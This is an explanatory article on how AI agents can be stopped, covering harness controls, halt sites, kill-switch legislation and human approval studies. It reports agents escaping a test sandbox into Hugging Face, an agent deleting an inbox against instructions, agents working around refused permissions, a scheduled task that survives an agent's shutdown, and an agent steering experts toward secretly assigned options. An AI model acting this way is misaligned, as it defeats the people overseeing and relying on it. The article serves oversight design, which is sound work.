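# Human and automated intervention for AI agents: who may stop an agent, and through what control

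## What it takes to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it take actions over several steps with limited supervision. An agent that gets a fact wrong may delete a file or pay the wrong account, where a chatbot would misinform its reader. Intervention means any act that limits or ends what an agent is doing, from refusing one action to shutting down every agent a company runs. It can come from a person or an automatic rule. Law and engineering have long dealt with stopping escalators, chemical plants and trains. Agents add a difficulty because their work runs on several firms' computers, and stopping it in one place may leave it running in another.

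How to stop an AI agent became an urgent question in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, two members of Congress introduced a bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the escape in July. The bill would require developers to keep the technical means to halt their most powerful systems. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued guidance on emergency controls for agents.

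### From a complaint to a payment

For example, a retailer might let an agent issue customer refunds. A customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived broken. Her message goes to the harness, the software that connects the model to tools, files and accounts and carries out the actions the model proposes. The harness runs on a server that the retailer rents from a cloud company. It sends the model the complaint, the retailer's standing instructions and a list of tools (look up an order, issue a refund, send an email). The model runs on the model provider's servers.

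The model returns text. The first reply contains a request to look up the order, so the harness looks it up and sends back the result. The next reply contains a request to refund £60 to the customer's card. The harness checks the request against its rules. If they allow it, the harness calls the payment company and presents a credential, a digital key that shows the caller may move the retailer's money. The payment company accepts the request and pays.

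The model can never move money by itself. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of thirty design decisions drawn largely from building one harness, Joshi (2026) tells builders to treat the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The legal scholar Perez (2026) concludes in *The Law of Stop* that because the harness is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever text the model produces.

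Telling the agent to stop is a much weaker measure, since the instruction is only more text for the model to process. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told her agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted her inbox anyway. She had first tried it on a small dummy inbox, but the real one was so big that the agent lost the original instruction. She stopped it by switching off her Mac, as the accountancy institute ICAEW recounts.

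### Sign, decision, actuator, record

Suppose the refund agent starts paying the same card repeatedly. A person or program has to notice a sign of trouble, such as eleven refunds to one card in an hour, and a person or program then has to decide that eleven is too many. Another component, the actuator, carries out the decision on the agent. Here it might be a gate in front of the payment company that stops forwarding refund requests. Afterwards, the retailer needs a record of the sign, who or what made the decision, when the stop took effect, and which payments were already on their way at that moment.

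Perez describes a similar division in a chemical plant's automatic shutdown system, where sensors take measurements, logic compares them with a threshold, and valves shut the plant down. Buyers of software for AI agents can mistake the equivalent of the valves, the control that stops an agent, for the whole system. The security company CrowdStrike sells an "AI Kill Switch" that ends an agent's process, blocks it from launching again and cuts its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objected that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it", and that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. CrowdStrike sells the switch as part of a platform that monitors agents, so the objection seems to apply less to the product than to buyers who ask only whether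 a kill switch exists.

A person or a rule can make the decision, and at different moments. In human approval, a person approves or rejects a proposed refund before the harness carries it out. In a manual halt, a person orders a stop while the agent is running, as Yue did. With an automated trigger, a rule or monitor orders an intervention without waiting for a person, for instance when the agent exceeds twenty refunds in ten minutes.

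A supervisor who declines a refund, a manager who halts the agent at midnight and a rule that counts refunds can all stop the agent's actions through the same gate. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) built such a gate as a small program outside the agent's own software. It holds an action until someone decides, drops the action if it is rejected, and lets nothing more through from a run after a cancellation or a timeout. The gate can only stop what passes through it, so every route by which the agent affects the outside world has to go through it.

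### How strong a stop, and how wide

Interventions come in four strengths. A hold keeps one action waiting, but the rest of the agent may carry on and do harm in the meantime. Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks, the toolkits from which developers build harnesses. Five of them can ask for approval before an action, and in all five the request suspended only its own branch of the work. If a parallel branch of the same step was sending a payment, the payment went out while the supervisor was still reading the request. Those tests used small scripted programs without a model, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it does damage. Live models triggered the fault in 215 of 1,200 runs, but on more natural benchmark tasks they made their changes one after another, so it did not appear.

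A pause suspends the whole agent and keeps its state. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a suspension that lasts until a specified condition resolves, with an optional time limit after which the agent resumes. That limit should allow for weekends. If someone pauses a refund agent on Friday evening with a twelve-hour limit, it starts paying refunds again on Saturday morning without anyone having decided that it should. When one design in Khan's tests resumed, it re-ran the interrupted step from the beginning and repeated an action it had taken before the pause. A refund agent with that design could refund the same purchase twice.

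Revocation withdraws the agent's credentials. A payment company, for example, then refuses every later request that carries the old key, including requests from a stray copy of the agent. The company may still complete requests it accepted before the key was revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from revocation. Short-lived keys help somewhat, because the agent's authority lapses unless a person or a program renews it.

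Shutdown ends the agent's processes, but a second copy of the harness with a live key can still make payments. An agent without a key can't pay anyone, even if it keeps running. A retailer that wants to be sure will probably shut the agent down and revoke its key.

Each intervention also has a scope, which may be one action, one agent, a group of agents or all of them. The retailer largely determines that scope when it issues keys, long before any emergency. If forty agents share one payment key, revoking it stops all forty. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that firms should divide their agents into small groups and give each workload its own identity, so that administrators can withdraw access piece by piece.

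Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. In a chemical plant, the running process controls heat and pressure, and an abrupt halt may release both, so operators shut the plant down in a set order to reach a safe state. An agent is in a safe state when people can leave it, and the systems it was changing, as they are without further harm. The refund agent pays the card and then marks the order as refunded. If it is stopped between those two steps, the next clerk finds an open complaint and pays the customer again. Reaching a safe state may therefore mean letting the agent finish marking the order, or giving a person a list of half-completed orders. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk system to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that it neither defines the term nor explains how to reach such a state.

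Any arrangement for stopping can fail through a missed stop, which is a failure to intervene while harm is under way, or a wrongful stop, which is an intervention when there is no such harm. In February 2026 a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its escalator buttons because it feared that wrongful stops by pranksters would make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Perez uses both cases to show that even a red button needs rules about who presses it and when.

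The retailer has the same trade-off. A limit of twenty refunds in ten minutes may catch a fraud, but it will also cut off honest customers on the day after a product recall. Raising the limit would help those customers but also make fraud easier.

### A payment already on its way

Suppose the harness sends the £60 refund request at noon and a manager presses stop one second later. The harness's process on the retailer's server ends, but the payment company has already received the request, with a key that was valid when it arrived. The company runs its own software on its own machines, so stopping the harness doesn't affect the request. The refund is an action in progress, which means the agent had already sent it to another system when the manager ordered the stop.

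Khan's commit point is the point past which a tool cannot undo its action unilaterally. For a payment, this is the request that captures the money. A gate can refuse the payment until that request is made. After that, someone has to contact the payment company to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* also advises. The number of payments that pass the commit point depends on the response delay, which is the time from the first sign of trouble until the intervention takes effect.

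Many stop controls only send a cancellation request and rely on the receiving software to honour it. *Airlock* (2026) compares how common frameworks handle this. CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and iterations. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, cancelling interrupts tools that periodically yield control but does not stop those that run straight through. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". In Khan's tests, actions took effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. Joshi's own desktop harness failed the item on stopping when Joshi scored it against the checklist in the catalogue. These results apply to particular versions, and developers can fix the faults. One framework in Khan's tests already does not allow a time limit on a tool that it cannot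 cancel.

An agent may also have arranged for work to continue after it stops, by passing a task to another agent, scheduling one for the night or launching a program that runs by itself. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing agents, describes a task that starts when a regular signal from the agent stops. Stopping the agent triggers the task, so the operator has to disable the task first. A refund agent could cause a similar problem without any scheming if the retailer has a backup program that takes over the refund queue whenever the main agent stops responding.

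### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt a running agentic system and argues that no single one of them stops the whole.

| Site | What a halt there does | What it leaves running or undone | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends the generation of new output | Instructions already issued, which the harness may still carry out | Model provider |
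| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the agent off from a tool, such as the refund function | The harness, which may retry, substitute another tool or find another route | The company deploying the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | Ends the harness | The model, for everyone else who calls it; the program can also start again elsewhere | The deploying company or its cloud operator |
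| The servers running the model | Leaves the harness without answers | The harness, with its tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The hardware beneath the model | Withholds access to processors | Chips already in operation, because export controls govern only their acquisition | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | All effects elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

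Stopping an agent at any of the six sites does not undo the messages, orders, payments and changed records that already exist outside the agent's own environment. Perez calls these the "blind spot" of stopping. The list of six sites is schematic and comes from a legal analysis rather than a test. Perez does not claim that it is complete, and notes that it omits the channel through which a group of agents communicated, a gap exposed by the July incident.

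For the retailer, the useful rows are the tool interfaces and the server running the harness, because it can reach both without asking another firm. It would also revoke the payment key and call the payment company. The NCSC's guidance, as summarised by Gulf News, similarly says that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, rather than simply end the agent's own processes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also advises organisations to keep the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the servers running the model separate where possible. This separation should make it easier to cut one off without losing the others.

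### Perez's four questions

A list of sites deals only with what is technically possible. Perez divides the problem of stopping into four questions:

- What can be interrupted, at which site, how quickly and with what collateral harm?
- Who may interrupt it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify the interruption?
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it?

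On this view, talk of a "kill switch" reduces the problem to the first question, whether a control can stop the agent. At the retailer, a gate in front of the payment company may do that quite well, but the night clerk who notices the repeated card number may have no authority to use it. The fraud team may want to see twenty suspicious refunds before it acts, while the finance manager would act on two. The customer who reports receiving her £60 twice has better evidence than any of them, but her message goes to the refund agent.

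## Who has the authority to stop an agent

Perez examined how often a harmful system keeps running because nobody has the authority to stop it. For each incident in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI systems, Perez recorded what stopped the system or, if nothing did, what was missing.

### What stops harmful systems

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Each read up to eight reports on each of 1,400 incidents, without seeing the other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements partly by personal judgement and partly under rules set beforehand. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

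Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the cases (about 80%). In 2016, for instance, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the way was clear. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is over as stopping the system.

The system was interrupted in the other 241 incidents. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Technical cutoffs built into the systems caused 32 stops, the fewest of any kind.

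Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. In 340 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something it required was missing. In 506 of those, the means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to make the owner use them. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, influenced bail and sentencing in American courts for years while critics documented its racial skew. The courts that heard challenges let it continue, and no other body was responsible for suspending it.

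For agentic systems the pattern reverses, with technology the missing part in 30 cases and authority in only five. This is weak evidence that the retailer should worry about its gate before it worries about who may use it, because Perez's definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The 30 cases consist of 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. A car that can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky needs better sensors, but that has little bearing on how a retailer stops refunds.

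In a Kiteworks survey reported in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested means of shutting down a running agent in real time. This is consistent with the six cases, which are too few on their own to show what software agents usually lack. Kiteworks is a software vendor with a commercial interest in the subject.

Perez's database holds only reported incidents, and a stop that works quietly seldom makes the news, so people probably stop AI systems more often than the 80% figure suggests. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

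The legal share is the least certain figure. Perez instructed both models to treat harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks platforms also lack the technology to catch deepfakes in advance could count all 249 as technical gaps, which would lower the legal share from 80% to about 41%. The finding that institutions do most of the stopping doesn't depend on this rule.

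### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI, and found binding provisions on stopping in seven. Only three deal with a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and the older of two Korean acts. The other four are the newer Korean act, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act, and they mostly suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it. For example, the Californian act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

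The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Provision | Who may or must act | On what ground | What the stop covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | The person whom the deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system; the provider must build in the means | That person's judgement | The running system |
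| EU, Article 26(5) | The deployer, which must act | Reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed | The deployer's own use |
| EU, Article 79 | The national market surveillance authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the rules | Sale and supply, including recall |
| EU, Article 82 | The same authority | A high-risk system follows the rules but still presents a risk | Whatever the operator must change to remove the risk |
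| EU, Article 83 | The same authority | Formal faults persist, such as missing documents | Sale and supply, including recall |
| EU, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Its own discretion | The availability of a general-purpose model |
| Korea, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer and provider, which must act; a state agency may also require it | A serious incident | The running system, by suspension or recall |

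Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can order a recall, which the Act defines broadly enough to include disabling a system already in use, but no public authority may press the Article 14 stop button itself. The operator carries out the recall and may have up to fifteen working days to do so. An agent making eleven wrong decisions an hour would make about 5,500 in those three weeks. If the operator does nothing, the authority must impose its own ban or recall. Under Article 81, once the EU finds that one country's measure against a rule-breaking system is justified, every member state must restrict that system.

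A deployer can act much faster but may not know when to. The provider writes the instructions for use, and the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover risks that the instructions leave out. If the deployer suspends its own use, the system still runs at every other customer. The Act then sets out who must inform whom, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

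The duty can also fall on a firm that is poorly placed to carry it out. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system legally becomes its provider, even if the firm that trained the model still runs it. The original provider must give the new one some technical help, but the Act ties that help mainly to showing that the system meets the rules.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that handles ordinary shop refunds probably won't count as high-risk even then.

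Under Korea's Article 60, any agency head may request a shutdown, and the firm that receives the request must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely would work in a real emergency. The science minister may recommend, but not require, that firms build an emergency shutdown, so a request could reach a firm that has nothing to activate.

Perez considers the division of responsibilities in Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete. The law obliges the developer and provider to act after a serious incident and lets the state require a suspension without waiting for them to fail. For systems already running when the law took effect, the state can also order a suspension if it foresees serious harm. None of the forty instruments, including Vietnam's, provides for stopping an agent at several of its six sites at once or specifies who may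 authorize a stopped system's return to service.

### The American bills

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, issued in June 2026, sets up voluntary government access to new models before release and explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. These laws do not give the offices that receive the reports any power to stop the model.

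The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would create a federal power over AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing in training and earn their operators at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that these operators would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users, reduce its computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut it down completely.

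The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident". Examples include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry it out on its own servers, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day.

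A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service, and that it applies only to the company operating the model, not to the cloud firms and gateways through which an agent works.

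The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it, the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system the company offers to outside customers. The attack began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

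Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave its use to the company. On 16 September he asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

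The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. According to ITPro, any such bill could take months to become law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by 29 September.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required large developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that set up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the panel must consider a kill switch as one option, but the order itself does not require one.

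### Should a government be able to order a stop?

Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports Lieu's argument that AI companies currently have no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their own systems. That is a good reason to create such a duty, but Kennedy's bill would also create one, and it leaves the decision to shut a system down with the company. To justify giving the government that power, Lieu also has to show that a company might have a working switch and fail to use it.

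Perez makes part of that case by pointing out that a developer designs the tests of its own model, interprets the results and loses money if the model goes offline. Aviation has long dealt with a similar conflict of interest. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The American order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The planes returned to service only after Boeing had changed the software and regulators had approved the repair. But a public authority can be slow to stop an important domestic company. The American regulator was the last major one to act, two days after China's.

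Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that officials could use the power in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) he calls it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". The Hugging Face attack supports his point about timing. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace the attack to its own agents. In that time the government would not have known which company to give an order to. Thierer also fears that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

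Paul objected that a kill-switch requirement could be too broad, asking whether doctors would need one for software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Paul's concern applies more to Kennedy's bill than to Lieu's, whose cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most medical software. However, a hospital product built on a covered model would still stop working if the model did.

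That kind of collateral damage seems to me the most serious objection. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a model's sudden disappearance could disrupt the businesses that rely on it. Offshore drilling offers a precedent. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed, and the government issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Lieu's bill reduces this risk by allowing measures short of shutdown, and developers might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

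The Indian Express notes that attackers could also target a remote stop. Lieu's bill would keep the controls on the company's servers and give the government no direct access to them. That should reduce the risk, although a forged order could still do damage.

A legal duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent seems easier to defend than a broad government power to order one stopped. A government order would probably be most useful when a company knows about a continuing harm and declines to act. In a fast attack, the target will usually have to respond first. Perez would have each order name the activity it stops, give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and specify what must happen before service resumes. Those limits would address much of the concern about misuse.

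### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government brought about the withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026, using a power designed for another purpose. Perez gives the following account. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It supplied the same model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies under the name Claude Mythos 5. In the public version, filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

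On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had ninety minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding, and it has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic complied but contested the order. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical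 facts".

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government checked it. Officials loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Further access returned on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive. This sequence of halt, repair, check and gradual return resembles the 737 MAX grounding, although no AI law required it.

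Lieu and Moran cite the episode in support of their bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The episode shows that officials without a dedicated power will use whatever power they have, and that the company may then have no clear way to challenge the evidence. But the bill's triggers, as listed by Anadolu Agency, mostly involve a system escaping control or causing great damage. A user's trick for getting past a filter, with no harm shown, doesn't obviously fit any of them. Officials might have used export controls even if the bill had been in force.

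Anthropic had no control that applied only to what the order covered, so it used a broader one, as a retailer would have to if it wanted to stop one of forty agents that shared a payment key. A retailer whose refund agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model that day through no fault of its own.

### An authority table for the refund agent

Since few of these laws would apply to a refund agent, the retailer has to decide who may stop it. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may stop AI that is built into purchased software. It is much better to settle that in writing before an emergency, and older industries offer some guidance.

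In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required its drivers, guards and gatekeepers to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a passing wheel and obliged the driver to stop. Any staff likely to be near an obstruction could therefore stop a train. Passengers on current British trains have less power, because an alarm pulled between stations only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. Similarly, any employee at a Californian oil refinery may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order it.

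The retailer can follow the same pattern. Anyone who sees trouble may raise the alarm and stop something small, while a wider stop requires someone who knows what else it will affect. The table below shows one way to arrange this. The last two rows describe powers that the retailer can't grant or refuse but needs to plan for.

| Who | What they may stop | Evidence they need | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|
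| User (the customer or a shop clerk) | The refund in question, by a hold | Their own account, such as a payment that arrived twice | The on-call operator, who may release the refund after checking |
| On-call operator | The refund agent, by a pause or by revoking its payment key | One clear sign, such as eleven refunds to one card in an hour, or a credible report from a user | The finance or customer service manager, while the agent stays stopped |
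| Security team | Every agent that shares a key or a fault with the refund agent, by revocation and shutdown | Signs of a stolen key, or the same fault in a second agent | The heads of the affected departments, to an executive named in advance |
| Model supplier | The model, for this retailer or for all customers | Whatever its contract and policies require, which the retailer may never see | The retailer, under its contract and probably after the event |
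| Regulator | What the law allows, usually through an order to the supplier or retailer | The finding that the law requires | The company that receives the order, through official review or the courts |

A broader stop needs more evidence because it does more harm if it is wrong. A customer who lies about a double payment delays one refund, while a security analyst who misreads a log could shut down forty agents on the busiest day of the year. Some misuse is inevitable when many people can raise an alarm. For example, the British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. The retailer should therefore make a user's hold easy to place and release.

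An objection should not restart the agent. If it did, the finance manager could undo a midnight stop with a phone call before anyone had looked at the payments. Lieu's bill likewise keeps an order in force during reconsideration. The retailer should also set a deadline for answering objections, or staff may hesitate to stop an agent if they expect to be without it for a week.

People who raise an alarm need to know that someone has received it. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The customer who reports receiving her £60 twice should reach a person who can pause the agent, and someone should confirm that they have received her report.

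With this table in place, the night clerk can hold the suspicious refund and phone the on-call operator, who can pause the agent without waiting for the fraud team's twenty cases. But neither can make the payment company cancel a refund it has already accepted, and Perez found no law requiring firms that share an agent's work to cooperate in stopping it. A similar gap hampered the response to the Conficker computer worm from 2008. The security firms and internet registries that contained it worked as volunteers, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything".

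The retailer can close part of that gap through its contracts with the model supplier, the cloud company and the payment company. These should specify whom to call at night, how quickly that person must act and how each side proves its identity. Perez warns that someone could hijack a system that obeys any plausible request to stop. The check on the caller's identity and authority should run outside the agent, so that the agent cannot reject a valid order or disable the control that enforces it.

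## How well people approve, watch and halt agents

The retailer's night clerk may now hold a refund, and the on-call operator may pause the agent. Whether they do so in time depends partly on which job the retailer gives them. They could be asked to approve refunds in advance, watch the agent work or halt it, and people can fail at each in different ways.

| Task | What the person must notice | What the person must understand | What the person must do | Time available |
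|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | One bad request among many routine ones | What the action will do, alone and together with earlier ones | Refuse it | As long as the queue allows, because the action waits |
| Watching | A wrong turn in the agent's work, with no prompt pointing to it | Whether the agent is making a mistake or handling an unusual case | Correct the agent or order a halt | Until the next harmful action, perhaps a few seconds |
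| Halting | That the agent is still acting | Which control will reach it | Operate that control | None to spare, because the agent keeps acting |

### Approving one action at a time

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and studied how they answered the agent's requests for permission. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about these answers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests.

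The testers had little to lose in a test environment, and a programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. The decline during a session may also partly reflect who reached fifty requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, the refusal rate for an obviously dangerous command was only one in seven, so more careful users could do several times better and still miss many.

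Some requests are also impossible to judge from what the user sees. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen that setting to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. A retailer could make the same mistake by asking its supervisor to approve "run refund script". She would have a reason to refuse if the request showed a £60 refund to a card that had already received ten refunds that day.

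A supervisor who sees only the current request might reasonably approve all eleven refunds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) raises this objection to approving actions separately, and adds that a reviewer with a full log must still be willing to reconstruct the combined effect. The paper recommends that each approval request restate what the user originally wanted, describe the combined effect of the actions and make claims the reviewer can check. The approval should also apply only to the exact action the reviewer saw.

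An agent that is refused permission may try to reach the same goal another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several requests and then saw the agent continue with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. A supervisor who refuses a suspicious refund should therefore check that the agent hasn't issued a gift card instead.

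### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed that figure into the field for the number of units instead of the value, and created a basket worth $444 billion.

A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024) found that the trader didn't spot the mistake and overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the shares and a prompt for final confirmation. Part of the order still went through.

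Some of the warnings came from hard blocks, which a trader could not override. Two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion in all, according to FX News Group's *FCA fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited £27.7M*. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European markets.

The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* concluded that the pop-ups had limited value because traders could easily click through them. The London desk had no hard block on an order's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had one, and a similar block in London would have stopped the entire basket. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* reports that regulators criticised Citigroup's real-time monitoring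 as ineffective and fined the bank £61.6 million.

The trader was checking an order they had just entered, and people are often poor at catching their own mistakes. A supervisor reviewing an agent's request is a little more detached. But the second pop-up suggests that better information alone won't be enough if the reviewer expects everything to be fine. The hard blocks worked without anyone's attention, though only on the part of the order their rules covered.

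### Taking the agent's word for it

An agent that asks for approval may also try to persuade the person who gives it. Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested how much such arguments sway experts. They asked 61 analysts, 50 of them working with Claude Code, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme for farms. The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one option, picked at random. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and change its position if the evidence went against that option.

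Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where about 50% would have meant the agent had no influence. Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

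Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad recommendation. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it, but people chose their own group and those without AI had less experience on average. A preference assigned at random still became the analysts' own view, often without their noticing, which is worrying for human approval.

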